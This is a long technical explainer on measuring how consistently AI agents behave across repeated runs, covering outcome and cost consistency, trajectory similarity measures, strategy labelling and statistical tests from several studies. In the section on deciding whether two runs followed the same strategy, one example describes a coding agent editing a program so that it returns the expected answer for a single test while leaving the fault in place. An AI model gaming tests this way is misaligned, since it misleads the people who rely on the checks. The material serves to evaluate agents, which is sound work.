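Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score that separates consistency from skill. For each task they take the observed success rate p̂ = c/m and calculate

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

and then average over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest at 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)². A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Seven successes in ten runs score 0.16.

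With few runs, the score is too high on average. For example, an agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true score of 0, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures. A three-two split scores 0.04 with probability 20/32, a four-one split scores 0.36 with probability 10/32, and five matching results score 1 with probability 2/32, so the average score is 0.2.

More generally, p̂ varies around the true probability p with variance p(1 − p)/m, which squaring turns into an upward bias:

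expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/m

Because 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − (2p − 1)², a simple formula removes the bias:

corrected score = (m × score − 1) / (m − 1)

For the random agent, this gives (5 × 0.2 − 1)/4 = 0. The corrected score equals twice the share of pairs of runs that agree, minus 1. With four successes and one failure, six of the ten pairs agree, so the corrected score is 0.2. A three-two split gives −0.2. Testers should keep these negative values when averaging over tasks, because replacing them with 0 would raise the random agent's average from 0 to 0.125.

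If all agents have the same number of runs, the bias doesn't change their expected order, though with five runs it shrinks the differences between them by a fifth. Comparing scores from different numbers of runs is riskier, because the same random agent would average 0.2 in a five-run study and 0.05 in a 20-run study.

Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation of an earlier preprint. The mistake was probably the formula that appears on Princeton University's *Methodology* page for the project. That formula divides the sample variance, which uses m − 1 in its denominator, by p̂(1 − p̂). For yes-or-no results, the ratio is m/(m − 1) whenever the runs disagree, apart from a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. The formula then subtracts the ratio from 1 and sets the negative result to 0. Four successes in five runs and three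 in five would both score 0, so the average score would just be the share of tasks on which every run agreed. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which formula produced them.

### Consistency and accuracy across 15 models

The study by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran every task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning over several steps. The researchers removed 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They used one scaffold per benchmark and set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it.

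Accuracy, the average success rate, climbed steadily over the two years, but outcome consistency stayed low and improved little. The study's overall reliability score, which also covers the agents' confidence estimates and their resistance to disturbances, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that every model had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. The small-sample bias can't explain why consistency improved so little, because every model had five runs and the bias would have shrunk a real improvement by only a fifth.

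An agent can become far more dependable at completing tasks while its consistency score stays flat, because the score counts consistent failure as much as consistent success. Suppose an old agent always solves 20 of 100 tasks, always fails 60 and solves the other 20 half the time. A new agent always solves 60, always fails 20 and solves the other 20 half the time. Both have a true outcome consistency of 0.8, but accuracy rises from 30% to 70% and pass^5 from about 21% to 61%.

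The *Unsatz* results show the same effect in real agents. The corrected scores are 0.47 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.53 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.77 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and 0.80 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two weaker agents score higher mainly because they failed most tasks every time, although they also attempted a larger set of tasks. The effect may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency in the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

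Nor is the score independent of accuracy, which is what Rabanser and colleagues intended for their measures. The uncorrected average over tasks can be rewritten as

outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4v

where a is the agent's overall success rate and v is the variance of p̂ between tasks. An agent that is right 95% of the time must score at least 0.81, even if its failures fall on tasks at random. An agent that is right half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. As a model's accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, this minimum falls from 0.36 to 0, so some agents could lose consistency on paper just by getting better.

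Readers can also use the formula to estimate outcome consistency from published results. Multiplying the standard errors in the Thinkingbox paper by the square root of 507 gives a standard deviation between tasks of about 0.430 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.367 for GPT-5.4. Outcome consistency is therefore roughly 0.85 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.63 for GPT-5.4, which agrees with the gap in pass^20.

The intraclass correlation, which Ji and colleagues report, is one way to adjust for accuracy. It is the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, so it is 0 if every task has the same chance of success and 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails. The agent that is right 95% of the time on every task would score 0 instead of 0.81. The four *Unsatz* agents are closer together on this measure, at 0.45 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.66 for DeepSeek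 v4.1 Flash and 0.69 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The correlation is undefined for an agent that succeeds in every run or fails in every run, and unstable for an agent that comes close to either.

A table of how many tasks the agent solved in 0, 1, 2, and up to m runs gives more information than any single number. It takes little space, and a reader can calculate all the measures above from it.

### Variation in cost and time

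Two successful runs can still differ greatly in what they cost. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls in one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls in another run of the same request. Their resource consistency score starts from the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

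The average covers each type of resource, such as money, time and the number of calls to the model. Suppose five runs of the meeting task cost 10, 12, 10, 14 and 14 cents and take 2, 4, 2, 6 and 6 minutes. The costs and times both have a standard deviation of 2, but the mean cost is 12 cents and the mean time is 4 minutes, so the CVs are 0.17 and 0.50. Their average is 0.33, and the score is exp(−0.33), or 0.72. A score of 1 would mean that every run used the same amount of each resource.

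The score can depend heavily on which resources are counted. Princeton University's measure counts errors as a resource. If one of the five runs had a single harmless tool error and the others had none, the coefficient of variation (CV) for errors would be 2.24, the highest value possible with five runs. Including errors would then cut the score from 0.72 to 0.38. It is safer to report the CV of each resource separately. It also helps to report the average amount used, because an agent that wastes the same amount of money on every run scores 1.

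Failed runs also complicate the score because an agent may give up early or continue until it reaches a limit. Rabanser and colleagues describe the score as covering only successful runs, while the *Methodology* page states that it does not depend on the outcome. The first version measures how predictable the cost of a successful run is, and the second measures how predictable costs are when failed runs are included.

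In the study, token and compute use varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, and most models became less predictable as tasks got harder. Gemini models and many Claude models took many more actions on the hard tasks. Anyone budgeting from easy tasks could therefore misjudge both how many tokens and how much compute hard tasks typically use, and how much that use varies.

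## Comparing the actions taken in different runs

An agent whose costs vary from run to run is probably taking different actions, and its trajectories show which ones. Raw trajectories almost never match, because the agent's wording changes even when its actions don't. Testers therefore reduce each trajectory to a short sequence of steps and measure how much the sequences differ.

### Turning a trajectory into a sequence

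The tester has to choose how much detail to compare for each action. When the meeting agent reads Ben's calendar, the tester can record the tool name ("read calendar"), the tool with its arguments ("read calendar: Ben, this week"), or a broader type ("look something up"). If the tester records only tool names, a run in which the agent reads Ana's calendar three times looks the same as one in which it reads all three colleagues' calendars. Including the full arguments distinguishes these runs, but it also makes two runs look different when the agent asks Ben the same question in different words.

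Coding agents often do everything through one tool that runs commands, so the tool name gives little information about each step. Banerjee and Raichura instead sort steps into searching for files, viewing them, editing them and running tests. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), an analysis of 2,500 coding trajectories, reports that listing the files an agent touched is too coarse, because two successful runs can touch the same files. The agent's choice of function within a file was more informative.

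The tester then removes details that make no difference to the work. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, give rules for doing this with agents that order tests and treatments through a hospital record system. They ran two small open-weight models five times on each of 50 tasks, at two temperatures. Two requests count as the same if they differ only in the sequence of their search parameters. When comparing the medical content of orders, they also ignore timestamps and the label beside a medical code, since "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" can carry the same code. At the lower temperature, the Llama model placed orders on 21 tasks, and their medical content never differed between runs of the same task. If differences in labels had been counted, it would have differed on 10 of the 21.

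Some details that look trivial affect whether an action succeeds. In some runs, the agent sent its order to the record server's general address instead of the address for that type of order. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical order to both addresses, the server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. Before ignoring a detail, a tester should check that the environment treats both versions alike.

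### Four measures on one example

Suppose an agent has to find out whether the programming language Python rounds 2.5 to 2 or to 3. It can search the documentation, read a page, write code, test the code and answer. Three runs go as follows:

| Run | Sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | search, read, answer |
| 2 | search, read, read, answer |
| 3 | search, code, test, answer |

The simplest measure is the number of distinct sequences, which is three. It counts one extra read as much as a new approach. It also tends to grow with the number of runs, as does any count of tasks on which runs differed at least once. In the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the Qwen model's orders at the higher temperature differed at least once on 10 of 20 tasks, but only 29% of pairs of runs differed. More runs could only raise the count of 10 but would not tend to raise the share of differing pairs, so averages over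 pairs are easier to compare between studies.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a number from 0 to 1, which most researchers subtract from 1:

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer sequence

Turning run 1 into run 2 takes one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Turning run 1 into run 3 takes one replacement and one insertion, and turning run 2 into run 3 takes two replacements, so both similarities are 0.5. The mean of the three similarities is 0.58.

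Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores order and compares how often each action occurs. Let p and q be the shares of each action in two runs, and let m be the average of the two. The entropy H, which is −Σ p log₂ p for the first run, is higher when a run spreads its steps more evenly over more kinds of action. The divergence is

JSD = H(m) − [H(p) + H(q)] / 2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two runs is 0 if both use the same actions in the same proportions and 1 if they have no action in common. To calculate it, average the two runs' action shares, take the entropy of the result, and subtract the mean of the two runs' own entropies. Run 2 has an entropy of 1.5 bits and run 3 has an entropy of 2 bits, so their mean is 1.75. Their averaged shares are 1/4 each for searching, reading and answering and 1/8 each for coding and testing, which gives an entropy of 2.25 bits. The divergence is therefore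 2.25 − 1.75, or 0.5.

Argument overlap is the number of argument settings that two steps share, divided by the number of distinct settings in both. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compares steps with the same number and averages over every pair of runs and every tool call that both runs reach. Suppose two runs each ask for five search results, but run 1 searches for "python round 2.5" and run 2 searches for "python rounding rules". The two searches contain three distinct settings and share only the number of results, so they score 1/3. If both runs then read the same page, that step scores 1. If one run reads a page and the other writes code, the step scores 0.

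| Runs compared | Edit similarity | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Argument overlap at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 1/3, 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The mean argument overlap of 0.38 is low partly because the tools differ at three of the seven steps. Over the four steps where the tools match, it is 0.67. Reporting both figures separates a change of tool from a change in how the agent uses the same tool.

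*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) also uses two simpler measures: whether the first actions match, and how much the sets of actions overlap. In the Python example, the first action always matches and the mean set overlap is 0.60. In the paper's customer-service tests, comparing first actions was uninformative because the agent usually began with a message to the user.

### Same tools, different arguments

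Yagubyan applied these measures to 19 office tasks. The tasks involved finding information, scheduling, calculating, combining several tools, and handling deliberately vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Ten simulated tools, including a calendar, an inbox and a contact list, always returned the same output for the same input. Six models ran every task ten times at temperature 1, producing 1,140 trajectories.

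| Model | Similarity of tool sequences | Argument overlap | Distinct sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

On average, edit similarity between tool sequences was 0.87 and argument overlap was 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably repeat a procedure but vary the details, such as search terms, date formats and the wording of messages. This is plausible, but the size of the gap between the two scores means little, because arguments have many more possible values than tool names. The overlap score also counts "Alice" and "alice" as different and gives 0 to any step where the tools differ.

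The agents' final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool sequences were identical. Yagubyan therefore advises developers to write automated tests that check tool calls instead of the answer's text.

Differences in arguments can be serious. Yagubyan found no link between argument overlap and correct results, but many of the differences in that study were in phrasing. In the hospital tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the Llama model's runs at the higher temperature differed in a medical code, a recorded value, a medication or a dose on 28 of the 43 tasks where it placed orders. The models tested had fewer than ten billion parameters and were compressed to four-bit form, so stronger models may show such differences far less often.

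In Yagubyan's study, 60% of first differences between runs appeared within the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could compare only the first two tool calls with a reference run. However, the easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and the hard ones 3.0, so differences had little chance to appear later. The hospital agents also usually diverged on their first turn, but they were limited to eight turns. A monitor for an agent that works for hundreds of steps would need evidence from runs of that length.

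Vague requests reduced argument overlap from 0.72 to 0.52 and tool-sequence similarity from 0.89 to 0.79. Yagubyan concludes that clear instructions matter more than the choice of model, but the comparison uses two different scales. The figure for vagueness, 0.74, is the difference in argument overlap divided by the standard deviation, while the figure for the choice of model is the share of variation it explains, 8%. With four vague tasks out of 19, a standardised difference of 0.74 also corresponds to a share of about 8%. For tool sequences, vagueness explains about 5% of the variation and the choice of model explains 15%, probably because Llama 3.3 scored so much lower than the other models. These shares slightly favour the choice of model, since dividing results into more groups explains more variation by chance. Vagueness may therefore have the larger effect on arguments, but the choice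 of model appears to have the larger effect on tool sequences.

With only three or four tasks in each category, one unusual task could change these results. The models are also several generations old. Real tools return changing data, so the same agents would probably vary more in actual use.

### Kinds of action and their order

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and compared both the kinds of action an agent took in different runs and the order in which it took them. They scored kinds of action as 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, and order as edit similarity. Agents scored substantially higher for kinds than for order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". In their example, a coding agent adding input checks to a login form may change the visible form first in one run and start with the server or the tests in another. The changing order makes the work harder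 to undo, even if every run succeeds.

The formulas in the paper guarantee the direction of this gap, so only its size is evidence about agents. The divergence cannot exceed the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence, so the score for kinds of action cannot be lower than the score for their order. In the Python example, the scores are 0.68 for kinds and 0.58 for order, even though no reordering would make those runs more alike.

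Princeton University's *Methodology* page for the project gives a different formula, which takes the square root of each divergence and compares only successful runs. If all three Python runs succeeded, this would lower the score for kinds from 0.68 to 0.50, below the edit similarity. Under this formula, a consistently higher score for kinds would be a real finding, so testers need to state which formula they used.

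A more direct way to isolate order is to compare the edit distance with the smallest it could be if the steps were freely rearranged. To find this minimum, the tester pairs off identical actions, counts the leftovers in each run and takes the larger count. Any distance above the minimum comes from order. For example, "search, read, answer" and "read, search, answer" have an edit distance of 2 and a minimum of 0, so the whole difference comes from order.

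### Finding the step where runs diverge

A developer who wants a steadier agent needs to know where its runs start to differ. Gupta and colleagues compared the runs of the documentation system that they ran ten times on each of 739 questions, which gave 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 in all. A language model judged the two answers not equivalent in 8,092 pairs (24%). For each of these pairs, the researchers aligned the two trajectories and looked for the first step at which the system acted differently.

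| First difference | Share of the 8,092 pairs |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Number of searches in the first round | 20.1% |
| Other differences in searching | 23.9% |
| Written reasoning | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Only the final text | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

When asked about administrative and usage reports, the system started one run with four searches, some of them about audit logs and analytics, and another with three narrower searches. The researchers suggest that fixing such planning decisions in advance might make the system more consistent, but they haven't tested this.

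Their results don't yet show that the number of searches causes answers to differ, because they looked for the first difference only in pairs with different answers and set aside the 25,163 pairs with matching answers. If a fifth of the matching pairs also started with different numbers of searches, this difference would not help predict whether the answers agree. Applying the same procedure to the matching pairs would test this.

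The shares also depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose and did not vary. They scored the similarity of the words in two search queries from 0 to 1 and counted any score below 0.40 as a difference in content. "Admin usage reports" and "admin report types" score 0.33 because the method treats "reports" and "report" as unrelated words. The searching categories also include 823 pairs, about 10% of the total, in which small differences in wording accumulated but no single step clearly diverged.

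Searching more consistently would not remove every disagreement. In 185 pairs, the system followed the same steps but made contradictory factual claims. For example, it answered once that "production sandboxes cannot be reset" and another time that they can be, with caution.

Matching steps by number becomes unreliable once one run takes an extra step, because every later step is misaligned. *GraphACM* (2026) instead matches steps by the state the agent has reached. In the meeting task, an agent that has read Ana's calendar and then Ben's is in the same state as one that has read Ben's and then Ana's, so the tester can compare what each does next.

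For coding agents, *SWE-Trail* (2026) uses a language model to compare a successful run with a failed run of the same task. The model is instructed to find the earliest lasting difference that matters to the outcome, such as a new theory of the fault or a different way of testing the repair. It is told to ignore updates to the agent's task list, harmless reordering and changes of wording, and not to assume that every difference caused the outcome. It may also report no meaningful difference.

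### How similarity scores mislead

Short sequences can look similar by chance. Suppose an agent always starts with a search and ends with an answer, and picks one of three tools at random for the step between them. Two runs match completely one time in three and otherwise have a similarity of 2/3, so their average similarity is 0.78. That is nearly as high as the 0.87 in Yagubyan's study, where the sequences were also short, even though the agent made its only decision at random. Leaving out the two fixed steps would lower the average to 0.33.

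Edit similarity also penalises extra length. If one run reads a single page and another reads six, with the same search before and answer after, their similarity is only 0.38. Merging consecutive reads into one step raises it to 1, but this can hide that an agent is stuck rereading the same page. Reporting the length of each run alongside the merged score avoids the problem. In long runs, an important difference can have little effect on the score. Replacing one step out of 50 with one that deletes a database lowers the similarity by only 0.02.

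Harmless reordering also lowers the score. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a cloud server. It has to create a network first and start the server last. In between, it can create a network switch and a security group in either order, and it can set the group's access rules any time after creating the group. The five steps therefore have three valid orders, and any two of these have an edit similarity of only 0.6. The researchers treat successful runs as different orderings allowed by one set of dependencies, which they estimate from the runs.

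With only a few runs, a tester can work out by hand which steps are interchangeable. *FAOPs* (2026), a paper on agent workflows, gives a rule for deciding this. Two steps can be swapped if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. Two steps that only read can be swapped if both see the same version of the data. By this rule, the meeting agent can read Ana's and Ben's calendars in either order, but it can't book a meeting before checking whether the time is free. Putting interchangeable steps into alphabetical order before comparing runs removes differences that come only from the order of those steps.

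The rule concerns how the steps affect the environment. A language model may still respond differently when it receives the same facts in a different order, so the tester should also keep the original sequences.

### Comparing runs of different tasks

A similarity of 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two runs would be if the agent were working on different tasks. An agent that starts every job with a search and ends it with an answer will score well on any set of short tasks. Yagubyan's study doesn't include such a baseline. To obtain one, a tester compares runs of each task with the same agent's runs of other tasks, using the same unit and measure. One way to express the result is

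similarity above baseline = (same-task similarity − different-task similarity) / (1 − different-task similarity)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.85 between two runs of the meeting task and 0.75 between a run of the meeting task and a run of another calendar task. The result is (0.85 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 0.4. It would be 0 if runs of the same task were no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if runs of the same task were identical. The other tasks should offer the same tools and take about as many steps, because comparing a calendar task with a coding task would make almost any agent look consistent. A low value is not necessarily a fault, since one procedure may suit all the tasks.

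*Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) also compares runs that followed the same written guide with runs of the same task that followed different guides. On one task, exact command overlap was 19.1% with the same guide and 12.1% with different guides. The overlap remained higher with the same guide after the researchers dropped the first two turns, so a shared opening didn't account for the difference. On a second task, command overlap was again higher with the same guide, but the similarity of action sequences was slightly lower, so comparing commands and comparing action sequences can lead to opposite conclusions.

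Banerjee and Raichura provide figures close to a between-task baseline for older coding agents. They trained a model to predict success from 12 features of a run, such as its length and the share of steps spent on testing, and compared runs by how much each feature contributed to the prediction. An agent based on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.35 for similarity between runs of the same task and 0.07 for all its runs together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81 and 0.83. Claude's runs of different tasks were as similar as its runs of the same task, so the 0.81 is not good evidence that it had a settled approach to each task.

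These figures depend heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, their six agents' scores across all runs ranged only from 0.28 to 0.54, and the large gap between the Claude and Llama agents disappeared.

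## Deciding whether two runs followed the same strategy

Two runs can use the same tools in the same order but follow different strategies. Suppose a coding agent is given a program that fails a test. In both runs, it searches the files, opens one, edits it and runs the tests again. In one run, the edit corrects a faulty calculation. In the other, the edit makes the program return the expected answer for that test alone, which leaves the fault in place.

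Two runs can also follow the same plan with different tools. In the meeting task, an agent can open the three calendars one at a time and look for a shared gap, or it can write a short script that downloads all three and lists the gaps. Either way, it books a time that is free in every calendar.

A strategy is the method an agent uses to try to reach its goal. Logs don't record it directly, so a tester has to infer it from the agent's steps, their arguments and anything the agent wrote about its reasons.

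### Ways to label a strategy

A coding scheme is a list of strategies with a rule for assigning each run to one of them. For the meeting task, the list could be "book from the calendars alone", "check with Ben before booking" and "ask everyone by message". People or a language model then apply the rule.

The same ten runs could count as five strategies under one rule and two under another, depending on how each rule treats small differences. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which studies agents that build machine-learning models, two solutions share an approach if they use the same family of models, even with different input features or settings. *FlowBalance* (2026) uses a judge to label solutions to mathematics problems. The judge ignores notation and the order of equivalent calculations, but separates a proof that uses coordinates from one that doesn't. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026)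 groups solutions more broadly, separating them only if their overall strategies are completely distinct.

A detailed scheme also shows how runs differ. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code and Codex the same survey data 20 times each and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The researchers described each statistical model the agents fitted by 174 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether it included a particular country. They compared models by Jaccard similarity, the same calculation as argument overlap. The median similarity between two models was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for Claude Code. Some pairs came from the same run, so the medians reflect differences within runs as well as between them.

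A fixed coding scheme misses whatever its designers did not anticipate. Alizadeh and colleagues accept that yes-or-no codes can miss tacit judgement. Automatic coding can also record a run incorrectly. A written plan may name a country to exclude it, so the researchers took the list of countries only from the agents' code.

Labelling by hand is slow. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 trajectories with more than 63,000 steps, so a model drafted the labels and two people reviewed them. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) left the labelling entirely to a model, which summarised the approach of each answer to a mathematics problem and then grouped the summaries. They told the model to ignore whether an answer was correct, which is a sensible precaution for agents too. But the summaries cover only the final approach, so a run that tried and dropped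 two plans would get the same label as one that went straight to the third.

Clustering groups similar runs without a list of strategies, so it can reveal approaches that nobody expected, but the groups depend on the similarity measure and on how many groups the tester asks for. Banerjee and Raichura sorted their coding trajectories into three groups to bring out another type of behaviour, although two groups fitted the data better. Testers also need to check the clusters against something a person would recognise as a strategy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups mathematics solutions by how training on one would affect the others, then compares the groups with solution methods labelled by a separate model. The groups matched the labels well, but this kind of clustering requires access to the model's training process.

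Many agents write a plan before they start, so a tester can compare plans without running the rest of the task. The agent may not follow its plan, though. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models per run, but it fitted 53 on average. Codex's plans implied about 19 and it fitted 18 on average, though the number ranged from 2 to 58 across runs.

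The last method describes each run by numerical features, such as its length and the share of steps spent on testing. This works for thousands of runs of unrelated tasks, but different strategies can produce the same numbers. The two coding runs at the start of this section could have identical features.

### Measuring how runs are spread across strategies

Suppose an agent does the meeting task ten times. Seven runs book from the calendars alone, two check with Ben first, and one asks everyone by message. Strategy entropy measures how widely the runs are spread:

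H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of runs that used strategy i. Here it is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332, or 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if all the runs used one strategy and 1.58 if they were spread evenly over three.

The chance that two different runs, picked at random, followed the same strategy is easier to interpret. Ten runs form 45 pairs. The seven runs that share a strategy form 21 matching pairs and the two that checked with Ben form one, so the chance is 22/45, or 0.49. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses the same calculation to measure agreement between nine judgements of one item.

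With few runs, estimated entropy is too low on average, because rare strategies may not appear. If an agent uses three strategies 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, its true entropy is 1.16 bits, but estimates from ten runs average 0.99 bits. About a third of ten-run tests would miss the rarest strategy. The matching chance does not have this bias, so it is better for comparing tests with different numbers of runs.

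A count of strategies also grows with the number of runs. Yeo and colleagues correct for this by calculating how many strategies would appear, on average, in a random group of k runs:

expected number of strategies = Σ [1 − C(m − nᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

where m is the total number of runs and nᵢ is the number that used strategy i. For the ten meeting runs, a group of three would show 0.99 + 0.53 + 0.30, or about 1.8 strategies. A tester who found two strategies in three runs of another agent therefore couldn't conclude that it had fewer than this one.

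These numbers are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, built the same study-planning agent in two software frameworks and calculated the entropy of each version's action sequences. The entropy was 0 for both because they recorded their work through the same five-step template. Arigbabu points out that this doesn't show the two versions behaved identically.

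### The Behavioral Consistency Metric

Banerjee and Raichura wanted to know whether an agent keeps the same approach when it moves to a different task. Their Behavioral Consistency Metric (BCM) takes four steps:

1. Describe each run by 12 features. They cover the number of steps, the average and maximum message length, the shares of steps spent searching, viewing, editing and testing, the share with errors, two measures of how varied the messages are, the longest repetition, and how often the agent switches between kinds of action.
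2. Train a model to predict from these features whether a run solved its task. The researchers divided the runs into five parts and made predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four.
3. Calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each run. The 12 contributions form the run's attribution vector.
4. Average the cosine similarity of these vectors over all pairs of runs.

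Cosine similarity compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their size:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₂b₁₂) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose only two features matter, run length and errors. Their contributions are 0.4 and −0.2 in one run, 0.2 and −0.1 in a second, and −0.2 and 0.4 in a third. The first two runs have a similarity of 1, although the contributions in the first are twice as large. Each has a similarity of −0.8 with the third, so the BCM, the mean of the three similarities, is (1 − 0.8 − 0.8)/3, or −0.2.

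The researchers applied the metric to 9,191 trajectories from six older systems repairing software. The cross-task score compares all of a system's runs. The same-task score compares attempts at one task, then averages the results over tasks with at least three attempts.

| System | Runs | Success rate | Cross-task BCM | Same-task BCM | Tasks in same-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 946 | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 | 60 |
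| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,938 | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 25% | 0.814 | 0.897 | 4 |
| Llama 405B | 1,191 | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 | 100 |
| Llama 70B | 2,000 | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 | 132 |
| Llama 8B | 2,000 | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 | 261 |

The three Llama agents were moderately consistent when they repeated a task but had almost no consistency across tasks. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that same-task and cross-task consistency are separate properties. They also note that GPT-4o and Llama 405B had nearly equal success rates but very different cross-task scores.

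The gap between the Llama agents and the others is weak evidence about the models. All three Llama agents ran in the same scaffold, SWE-agent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. The scaffold can also change what a feature means. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64,380 runs of 126 combinations of model and scaffold. In 47 combinations, runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed, and in 48 the opposite was true. The scaffold explained 64% of the variation in the link between run length and success, compared with 10% for the model. A single predictor trained on all six systems may therefore be wrong about what a feature means for some of them.

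The predictor was also fairly inaccurate. Its AUC was 0.69, meaning it scored a random successful run higher than a random failed one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attribution vectors explain this predictor's output, so they may be weak evidence of what caused success.

The most serious problem is that the gap disappears when the 12 features are compared directly. Banerjee and Raichura argue that the attributions capture a signal that is hidden in the raw features. But the predictor might have learned to recognise the systems, for example by the length of their messages, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't run the controls needed to rule this out. They expect the ranking of systems to be more reliable than the size of the gap, but the ranking also changed when the raw features were compared.

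The gap between same-task and cross-task scores is better supported, because it appears within each Llama agent and so can't come from a difference in scaffold. It may not be a weakness, since an agent that adapts its approach to each task would show the same gap. Banerjee and Raichura applied the raw-feature check only to the cross-task scores, so it is unclear whether the gap depends on the predictor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs of the same task were instead less alike than its runs overall, possibly because the 60 tasks with repeated attempts were unusual. Banerjee and Raichura call their use of "strategy" informal, since the features don't show whether an agent had the right idea about a fault.

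### Testing whether rewording changes the strategy

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, propose two statistical tests of consistency. They changed the wording of tasks by paraphrasing them, translating them into another language and back, or adding typing errors and irrelevant text. In some tests, they changed the task's environment instead. Where they changed the wording, their results reflect sensitivity to wording as well as variation between runs of an identical task.

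The first test compares outcomes by averaging the similarity of all pairs of results, a kind of average called a U-statistic. In the experiments, a pair scored 1 if both runs passed or both failed, and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that the true average is 1, meaning perfect agreement. Testing this hypothesis is of little practical use, because a single mismatch disproves it. If agreement were perfect, the estimated spread between tasks would be zero, and the test statistic would be undefined because it divides by that spread. Reporting the average itself, with a margin of error, is more informative.

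The second test compares trajectories, and its null hypothesis is that the original and reworded tasks produce the same distribution of trajectories. An agent can pass this test while using several strategies, provided that rewording doesn't change how often it uses each one. The test is based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the original runs + average similarity within the reworded runs − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

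Raj and colleagues measure similarity with kernels, functions that compare action sequences in ways related to edit distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence. A simpler example uses strategy labels, scoring a pair 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the ten original runs split 7-2-1 across three strategies and ten reworded runs split 2-7-1. The average similarity within each set is 22/45, or about 0.49. Between the sets, 29 of the 100 pairs match. MMD² is the sum of the two within-set averages minus twice the between-set average, which is 0.49 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.29, or about 0.40. If the reworded runs also split 7-2-1, 54 pairs would match and MMD² would be about −0.10. The estimate can be negative because it averages zero when the two distributions are the same. The full test averages MMD² over many tasks and checks whether the result is too far above zero to be chance.

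An agent is sometimes right to change its strategy. In one test, Raj and colleagues moved the description of a software fault from the prompt to a simulated issue tracker, so the agent had to fetch it before starting work. That extra step changes the trajectory, so the null hypothesis that trajectories stay the same isn't a sensible standard for this case.

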